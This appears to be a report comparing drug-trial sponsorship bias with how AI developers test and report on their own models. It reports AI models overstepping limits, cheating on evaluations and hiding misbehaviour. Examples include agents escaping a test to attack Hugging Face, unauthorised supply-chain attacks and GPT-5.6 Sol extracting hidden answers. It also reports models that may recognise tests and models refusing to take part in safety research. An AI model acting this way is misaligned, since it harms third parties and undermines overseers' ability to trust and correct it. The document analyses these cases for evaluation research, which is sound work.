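MDedge, a medical news site, reports that the doctors were 36% less likely to prescribe the drug after a trial of low rigour than after one of medium rigour. They were 32% less likely to prescribe it after an industry-funded trial than after one that disclosed no funding, and half as inclined to prescribe it after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health. Disclosing industry funding therefore reduced their willingness to prescribe nearly as much as a drop from medium to low rigour did. However, the disclosure also told the doctors that the lead author had a financial tie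 to the company.

The doctors' answers suggest that they discounted the industry-funded trials too much. They rated the methods of those trials as less rigorous, although the summaries described the same methods regardless of who had paid. Lundh's team found that real sponsored trials are about as rigorous as others by the usual measures, and better blinded. A doctor who marks down both the methods and the results because of the funding has counted the funding twice.

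The doctors also preferred trials that had no funding disclosure to trials that disclosed industry funding. But a missing disclosure is weak evidence of independence, because fewer than 20% of abstracts of randomised trials in leading journals name the funder, according to *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*. If readers trust a trial less for disclosing industry funding but not for omitting its funder, companies have a reason not to disclose.

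A weak comparator distorts a rigorous trial as badly as a sloppy one, which makes it easier to defend the doctors for discounting both by similar amounts. According to a post on the NEJM blog defending the doctors, even an eight-page article cannot record every decision behind a trial.

Discounting a seller's research too heavily can also do harm. Industry pays for a substantial share of clinical research, and Kesselheim warned in Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that blanket distrust could keep good research from reaching patients. To rebuild trust, he suggested greater transparency and independent review of trial data. If readers ignored every favourable result from an AI developer's own tests, they could delay a useful and safe product. They would also give the company less reason to test carefully, since a thorough test would earn it no more trust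 than a careless one.

Not all doctors react so strongly. In the French trial of funding statements, 354 general practitioners read summaries of 75 real studies, all with industry funding and favourable conclusions. Disclosing both the funding and the authors' financial ties lowered their confidence by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the Dutch psychiatrists, those who had recently received money from a drug company rated the imaginary trial 1.27 points more credible than the others did, but there were only 14 of them. Readers can have interests too, and a customer who has already built a product on a company's model may be as keen as the company to believe it is safe.

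### From medicine and aircraft to AI models

The ways of biasing a drug trial all have counterparts in testing an AI model. A developer chooses a comparator when it reports that a new model is only slightly more dangerous than its last one, which may already have been dangerous. Deciding how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities is like choosing a dose. The model's score on an exam about laboratory procedures is a surrogate outcome for how much it would help someone make a weapon. The developer also decides which tests go into the system card. It could make all these choices in good faith and report every score accurately, and still produce a card biased towards release.

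The figure of 1.27 does not carry over to AI safety tests, because the incentives differ. A drug company usually wants its trial to detect a benefit. Careless work tends to blur a real benefit, so the company has a commercial reason to run the trial well, which may be part of why sponsored trials score so well on quality. An AI developer gains if its safety test detects nothing, so careless work can help it. The closest medical equivalent is a sponsored study of a drug's harms, and on harms Lundh's team had only four papers and an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Medicine therefore offers very little evidence on whether sponsors overlook dangers more often, though its evidence that they find benefits more often is strong.

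AI testing also lacks an accepted protocol. Medical researchers broadly agree on what a sound trial looks like, so Lundh's team could check sponsored trials for ordinary flaws and conclude that such flaws did not explain the difference. When testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, one company may use 50 tasks and another 200, with different tools and thresholds, and an outsider can't easily tell a convenient choice from a reasonable one.

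Drug companies must also enter many of their trials in a public registry before the results are known, so that outsiders can follow up on trials that are never published. The system is incomplete, and the American rules cover only a minority of trials that test a treatment on people. AI developers have no compulsory registry of safety tests. Bero and others could study what drug companies had left out because courts, regulators and registries had kept some record of it, but for most AI tests only the company has a record.

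However badly the FAA used its authority, it had written the safety standards, had delegated the checks to Boeing and could take them back. An AI developer in the United States, by contrast, sets its own thresholds, and no agency has to certify its model before it goes on sale. Aircraft accidents also leave wreckage and flight recorders for investigators to examine, whereas investigators might never learn that a model had helped someone plan an attack. An AI company could therefore go on believing an overly favourable safety evaluation for longer than Boeing could.

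Finally, AI models change too quickly for anyone to collect the kind of evidence that Lundh's team used. A statin is still the same drug ten years after it goes on sale, so researchers can test it again. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before outsiders have finished examining it. To detect a difference between 50% and 64% reliably, a researcher would need roughly 200 company tests and 200 independent ones, all comparable, but the leading developers release only a handful of major models a year. For the foreseeable future, anyone who wants to know how far developers' financial interests affect their verdicts will have to examine individual reports and compare them with whatever outsiders have checked.

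## Are AI developers' safety reports one-sided, and what have outside checks found?

Developers and outsiders tested several of the same models in 2025 and 2026, so readers can sometimes see how a developer's choices affected its published results. These choices include which dangers to test for and what to leave out of the system card. It is harder to show that a company made them in its own favour, because a weak method can distort a result as much as a self-serving one.

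### Choosing the dangers

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas OpenAI had not prioritized internally. One of these was whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that every model from both companies did this occasionally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 slightly more often than the others.

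Anthropic knew to test for whistleblowing because it had seen its Claude 4 models do it. The dangers a company tests for therefore depend partly on what has surprised it before, so a missing test doesn't prove the company was avoiding a bad result.

Companies also tend to build tests around their own models' failures. OpenAI tested whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to persuade it not to. The test conversations came from people who had searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and the Claude models did better than any of OpenAI's. OpenAI had expected this, since a conversation that makes one model fail may not work on another. Such a test is hardest for the developer's own models, but it may miss weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

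### Drawing out what the model can do

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, offers the clearest recent evidence of how much a test's set-up can affect the score. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, a harness being the software that presents tasks to a model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

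| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced a score of 98.6%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. The ARC Prize Foundation got the same score using the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, so the company's number was accurate. The foundation considers both this harness and the Standard one legitimate. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

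TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on a different harness, the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had complained in July that the official set-up understated Sol's ability, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled the score.

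Capability scores like these are only indirect evidence about safety verdicts. A high score on a puzzle benchmark helps a company sell its model, so the company has good reason to get the best performance it can. On a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, a low score is more convenient. A company that used its best harness for the benchmarks it advertises and a basic one for its danger tests could make the model look much less dangerous than it is, while reporting every score correctly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with Astra, which it placed in its highest category of cyber risk. But any developer could easily state whether it used the same harness and budget for both kinds of test.

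The limit on computing time in a test matters because models often do better with more of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from many companies, found that raising the usual limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast the best ones seemed to be improving. A developer that kept the same limit for years, perhaps just for consistency, could miss part of the improvement in its newer models.

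Poor elicitation can also work against the tester's own interests. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic tested whether models could secretly carry out a harmful task while doing a harmless one. Its own Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's and so looked more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to Anthropic's set-up, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between steps and probably held OpenAI's reasoning models back. Because this flaw made OpenAI's models look safer, it is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to discredit a competitor.

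### Scoring cheats and refusals

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

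| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. If a company had promised extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 24 hours, it could have reported that Sol was below the threshold using the first method, or above it using the second. Both methods are defensible, since a model that breaks the rules hasn't shown that it can do the task properly, but a model that can find hidden answers may be more dangerous than one that can't. A company could remove much of the suspicion by choosing its scoring rule before seeing the results.

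AISI found that every model it tested, including Sol, tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests by doing something forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A system card that reports a score without saying how the testers treated cheating therefore leaves out something that can affect that score.

Refusals raise a similar difficulty. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models knew when they were unsure, but complained that refusing made them less useful. Suppose one company's model answers 30 questions out of 100, getting 10 right and 20 wrong, and another's answers 90, getting 40 right and 50 wrong. Both companies can truthfully advertise the better result, the first by counting wrong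 answers and the second by counting right ones.

Missing results can also affect comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the organisers had excluded nine that used a fallback model. The exclusion raised Fable's score if those nine tasks were unusually hard and lowered it if they were easy.

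### Drawing the line and marking the answers

A developer can also influence a result by choosing which incidents are serious enough to count. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 tasks based on the company's own programming work and flagged any behaviour that its users would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for "higher-severity" misbehaviour. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, puts the counts at level three or above at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

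But Socket also reports that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not mention this in its overview. Someone who read only the overview would have correctly learned that Astra caused fewer serious incidents, but might have assumed that every kind of misbehaviour had become rarer.

The company's choice of grader also matters. In Anthropic's half of the 2025 exchange, Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, including those of its own family of models. Bowman and colleagues hid the name of the model being scored, although a few models identified themselves. Claude might still have given higher scores to answers written in a style like its own. But it often scored OpenAI's o3 as high as the best Claude models or higher, so any favouritism was too weak to put Claude first.

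OpenAI also used automatic graders, and in one test their mistakes put Claude behind o3. After OpenAI accounted for the mistakes, the two companies' models performed about equally. OpenAI's staff had checked a result that favored their own product, as a critic of one-sided reports would want. They also knew that Anthropic would see the results before publication, whereas a company testing only its own model has no such reader.

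### What the public does not get to see

Outsiders find it hardest to judge what a company left out. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and AISI and another outside group published their own evaluations. Even so, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) objects that Anthropic blacked out key sections of the risk assessment and relied largely on internal methods, so other researchers could not repeat the work behind its safety claims.

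A company can have a good reason for blacking out a passage. A full description of a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon, and other details might help a thief steal the model. But a reader can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or because it was embarrassing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models and might benefit from the stricter audits it recommends. However, readers can check the paper's claim about missing information by opening a few system cards.

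Researchers have proposed standard formats for these reports. *EvalCards* (2025) recommends that developers name each benchmark and report the score, the metric and how they prompted the model, so that others can repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) separately covers whether others can rerun a test, how much of the relevant information the developer has reported, and whether the result came from the developer or an independent party. In the consultations behind that format, nearly all the technical evaluators brought up whether tests can be rerun, while all the policy specialists brought up who produced the results.

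The separation is useful because a report can do well on one count and badly on another. A company might publish everything needed to rerun its most favourable test, while an independent tester might give a balanced account of work that nobody else can repeat. Some of the gaps would also be easy to close. According to the NeurIPS paper, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could run it under the same conditions.

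These papers make proposals but do not count how many developers' safety reports fall short. The 2024 transparency index that Bommasani and colleagues cited has figures for 14 developers, but it measures how much they disclosed, not how balanced their tests were.

### What the two companies found in each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models are the most direct case of one developer checking another. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

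Anthropic's testers had an AI agent play users in difficult or suspicious situations, in more than a thousand long conversations. They concluded that o3 behaved about as well as their own best models, or better, on most tests. They were more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially because those models cooperated too readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 tended somewhat to flatter users or agree with them too much.

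Anthropic's summary gives OpenAI's o4-mini the same praise as o3, but the body of the report describes o4-mini as worse than the best Claude models on many measures. Cochrane's reviewers found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored drug trials than in others. Anthropic's summary was also too generous, but to a competitor's model, which suggests careless summarising rather than commercial bias.

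OpenAI's results were also mixed. Claude did best at keeping to its operator's instructions and less well on some other safety tests. On tests for scheming, in which a model might deceive people to reach a goal, OpenAI reported that its o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 performed best overall. Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini was similarly weak.

Each company could have gained by making the other's models look bad. Neither seems to have done so, perhaps because each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models in return. That could also have encouraged them to go easy on each other, and the published reports can't rule that out. Still, both companies included results unflattering to themselves.

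The exchange mostly confirmed what the companies already believed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests supported OpenAI's finding that reasoning models behave better, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic had found. The exchange could not check a decision to release a model, because the companies had already released all the models tested. Neither company re-examined the other's estimates of how much its models could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it did not publish scores for deception and self-preservation because its automatic tester and grader had worked poorly in those scenarios.

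Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing. They take a lot of organising, and testers often don't know how to get the best out of another company's models. Publishing the test materials would let more people check the results, though developers could then train their models to pass.

### An outside opinion on a developer's risk claims

METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and gave both a capability score and an opinion on one of OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI's rules include a Critical level for models that could dangerously speed up AI development by improving themselves. METR agreed with OpenAI that Sol had not reached that level.

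METR's agreement with OpenAI adds less independent support than it seems to. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR based its opinion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores had been too low, METR's opinion would have been wrong for the same reason as OpenAI's. OpenAI also had to approve the text, though METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

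METR learned things it could not have found just by testing the model. OpenAI let it read the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which Sol had tried to hide its misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch and report misbehaviour of this kind, it would probably notice something worse.

In a warning that became important a few months later, METR also said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought no ordinary test before release could determine whether they had, since that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

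### Government tests of unreleased models

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In its overview, published on the day of release, OpenAI said that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope".

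AISI had also tested Astra before its release, in a simulation of the internet, with the filters that block hacking switched off. It published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

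The two tests therefore ranked the models in opposite orders. OpenAI's figure could still be correct, because AISI used different tasks. AISI's first instructions may also have been unclear about what was allowed. After AISI rewrote them to limit the task to a listed set of local systems, Astra still completed such attacks, but only "occasionally", according to Help Net Security. Astra often sent a request for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement.

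Skill probably also explains part of the difference. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so the share of completed attacks reflects a model's ability as well as its inclination to attack. AISI also thought Astra might have realised it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. For all these reasons, 29.2% is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use.

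AISI's result is strong evidence against the broad statement in OpenAI's overview. Astra stayed within its scope better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but worse in at least one other reasonable test. The claim would have held if OpenAI had written "in the situations we tested". Customers who read the overview in early September had only the company's account of the comparison.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, also doubted OpenAI's result. Transformer reports that he found it discouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero, because this suggested to him that OpenAI had been "papering over specific problems". METR's warning about Sol's successors raises a similar concern.

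If critics take a high rate of misbehaviour to show that a model is unsafe and a low rate to show that it has learned to hide, no result could ever count in the company's favour. Testing the model in situations its developer did not prepare for avoids this problem. A general improvement in Astra's behaviour should have appeared there too, while a narrow repair would not. AISI ran roughly this kind of test, and the result fits Greenblatt's explanation better than OpenAI's, though a single test with so many complications can't settle the matter.

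Other outside tests supported OpenAI's statements about Astra. The company had judged that the model met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports large gains over the previous model on all but Irregular's hardest tasks, which neither model could solve. OpenAI had also checked one of its own results, a 100% score on a test of exploiting software flaws, because it worried that Astra had seen the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol.

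In December 2026, AISI published a harder test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while Sol always failed. AISI had expected the network to withstand any model released that year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

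TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers were getting a model with stricter safeguards. This is a fair reply, but it also means the test could reveal little about the company's final verdict, which concerns the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025, says that AISI had found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

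AISI has also tested whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* covers four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and reports no confirmed case of sabotage. But some of the models often refused to take part in the research, which left them fewer chances to sabotage it and makes the result less reassuring.

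AISI can also give different companies' models the same test, which developers seldom do in their own reports. On its expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4% pass rate, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Readers can't make that comparison from two system cards if each company used its own tasks and harness.

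### Bias or weak methods

Outside testers make mistakes too, even when they have nothing to gain from the result. A configuration error in the December test gave both Astra models more access to the network than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders and was simpler than most real ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These faults made the models look more dangerous, but AISI noted that a better harness or a larger budget could have improved the models' results.

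AISI had made a more serious mistake in July. In 10 of the 122 runs of one cybersecurity test, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI admitted that its own design choices had partly made this possible, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. So an outside tester's result isn't automatically correct when it differs from a developer's.

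Some weaknesses affect both developers' tests and outside checks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the company and the government will both get results that are too favourable, and their agreement will be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

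The direction of the errors can help somewhat to distinguish bias from bad methods. Weak methods produce mistakes in both directions, while a financial interest should push them mostly towards a favourable verdict. In the 2025 exchange, several flaws hurt the company running the test or helped its competitor. OpenAI also reports bad news in its overview of Astra. Two of the overview's seven main points are that the model has reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor, both of which a purely promotional document would have left out.

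The overview's claim about scope is more troubling because it goes further than the evidence in a way that helps sales. The overview also doesn't mention credential searches, and that omission helps sales too. Two examples from one company, chosen because outsiders happened to notice them, are much too few to show a pattern.

To go further, researchers would have to measure a sponsorship effect, as Lundh's team did for drug trials. Apparently nobody has done this for AI safety evaluations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines who funds AI research and how it is cited, but not whether results favour the funder. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), on research into language software, takes its evidence of bias from other fields. It cites the Cochrane review and an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely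 by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry funding.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can skew the published evidence without any misconduct. The company can fund researchers who already hold views that suit it and leave them free to work as they like. The researchers may all be honest, but the evidence as a whole will still favour the company. AI developers could produce the same effect by promoting testers whose methods seldom delay a release.

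Researchers could measure the effect by pairing a developer's judgement with an outsider's on the same model and the same danger. This would take far fewer tests than comparing unrelated judgements. If the developer's judgement were more reassuring in 15 of 20 pairs, that would be unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

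Even then, the researchers would have to allow for differences in access. A developer knows its model better and has longer to test it, so it should find more of the model's dangerous abilities than an outsider does. If both reported the same level of danger, the developer might have understated what it found. In a fair comparison, the outsider would have the same harness, computing budget and time, and both sides would record their scoring rules before either saw any results.

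## Should a developer be believed when it says that its model is dangerous?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules. OpenAI wrote that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company began releasing it. Critics could ask why OpenAI was selling a model it called dangerous, or suggest that the warning was a way of boasting about it. They could also have questioned a claim that Astra was safe, since OpenAI would make money if people believed it.

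AI developers face a harder version of the Houtlosser dilemma than Wilma did as a director of a coal company. Wilma had nothing obvious to gain by calling acid rain serious, whereas a warning that a model is powerful may attract customers.

The two replies to a warning are hard to reconcile. Accusing the company of hypocrisy assumes that the danger is real, or at least that the company believes it is, while accusing it of advertising assumes that it is exaggerating. Each charge may be right about a different statement. But a critic who uses whichever charge is handy poisons the well, because he would accept nothing the company could say about its model. To avoid this, he has to choose one charge and give evidence for it.

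### Warning of danger and building anyway

A company that builds a technology it fears is inconsistent only if its fear requires it not to build. Anthropic denies that fear requires this. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. It says that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. On this view, someone who fears AI has a reason to help build it, as long as others will build it anyway.

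This answers the charge of hypocrisy by explaining the apparent contradiction, which Walton's critical questions allow. How good the explanation is depends on what a careful company achieves by staying at the frontier. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives some evidence for it. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in 2023. Eleven others have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. Fewer companies would probably have imitated Anthropic if it had no competitive models.

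However, any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The argument also relies on Anthropic's judgment of its own carefulness, and it supports the conclusion that suits the company commercially. It sets no level of danger at which Anthropic would have to stop while a less careful rival continued. And every strong model that Anthropic releases gives its rivals another reason to hurry, a harm that has to be weighed against the safety research. These objections don't show that Anthropic is insincere, but they are good reasons to suspect bias and not to accept the argument on the company's word.

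Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund criticise Anthropic's conduct. They argue that if no company can risk slowing down alone, then by Anthropic's own logic it should be pressing hard for regulation that would slow everyone down. They think it is doing less than that logic requires, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult. Anthropic writes in its policy that third-party governance of all the leading developers is probably the best solution, so critics can fairly compare its political activity with that statement.

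The policy also requires Anthropic to leave a record that critics could use. If it proceeds with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, the benefits of going ahead and the steps it took to encourage regulation. Its board and the separate trust that elects most of the directors must both approve.

### The promise to pause

The same policy provides the best-documented case of an AI developer going back on a safety commitment. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, called this pledge perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge.

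| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals' conduct affected this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures | Rivals' dangerous models were no excuse, though an "extreme emergency" could be |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | When it could not yet provide the security that a model's abilities required | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
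| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only with very powerful models, and in two situations | It would delay if it had a significant lead, or if every close rival had strong safety measures that it had yet to match |

In the main text of version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it would withdraw a model from use, or even delete it, if no temporary measure could make it safe enough. A footnote made an exception based on rivals' conduct. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the danger would be small in such a case, and that it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

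Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned the stronger safety measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The company kept its existing protections. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (policy update log, Anthropic 2026). Every company already has that freedom, so the clarification gives outsiders no new commitment to hold Anthropic to.

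Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that the risk was high. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and a report in which the research organisation RAND said that the strictest level of security for AI models is "currently not possible".

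The change came while Anthropic was under pressure from the Pentagon, as Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes, but the timing alone doesn't show that the pressure caused it. Chris Painter, a director at METR, told *TIME* that he liked the emphasis on public reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a sharp line, a company can justify one small step after another until it does something it would once have refused to do.

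### What the broken promise is evidence of

Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 positions conflict. In 2023 it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, but in 2026 it gave those companies' conduct as its reason for dropping the pledge. Anthropic put both positions in writing, so a critic doesn't have to guess at hidden commitments.

It is harder to argue that Anthropic never meant the pledge. The company announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions on its website. It also made the change before the pledge had forced it to stop anything, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen". A company that had only pretended to mean the pledge would have had little reason to give up the pretence early. But a company loses less by withdrawing a promise before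 anyone tries to hold it to its word.

Williams and Freund mainly criticise the impression Anthropic gave. The footnote had always made the pledge conditional in principle, but many people thought it was binding and the company failed to correct them. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, mentioned no exception for rivals when she summarised the pledge, saying that if Anthropic believed its tools' abilities outstripped its control over them, "they would stop building them".

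On the day of the share listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a more exact promise to the same effect, which had written thresholds and a named officer to apply them. That withdrawal is a reason to expect Anthropic to keep the newer, vaguer promise while doing so is easy, and to give the promise little weight when a rival is close behind.

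The commitments that replaced the pledge deserve some caution too. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". On 2 April, 37 days after the new policy took effect, it reported that it had achieved two of them. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, for which it then set more detailed goals. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it. Williams and Freund complain that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and so is "grading its own homework". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four revisions between February and July. Anthropic described several of the changes as minor, but commitments that it can rewrite every few weeks offer limited security.

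The change gives much less reason to doubt Anthropic's measurements. If the company reports that a model completed 22 of 50 hacking tasks, a later decision about pausing doesn't affect whether that number was accurate. Breaking a promise is also a different failing from misreporting a result. People often break promises because circumstances change, but that doesn't excuse a false report.

A developer's verdict on whether its model is dangerous depends partly on judgement. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its staff will have more to interpret after the results are in. The chief executive, who has a large shareholding, and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The earlier, fixed thresholds also required interpretation. Two weeks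 before version 3.0 came out, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

The old pledge may also have made reassuring verdicts less trustworthy. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave it a reason not to find that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because such a finding would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. If that is right, dropping the pledge should make its staff more willing to admit danger. But by the same reasoning, an admission now has less serious consequences for the company, so it is weaker evidence of danger than it would have been under the old policy.

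### What the Critical label cost OpenAI

A developer's unfavourable evaluation of its own model deserves more weight than a favourable one only if it runs against the company's interest. OpenAI's warnings about Astra are a rough test case, because the harm and the benefit to the company are both partly visible.

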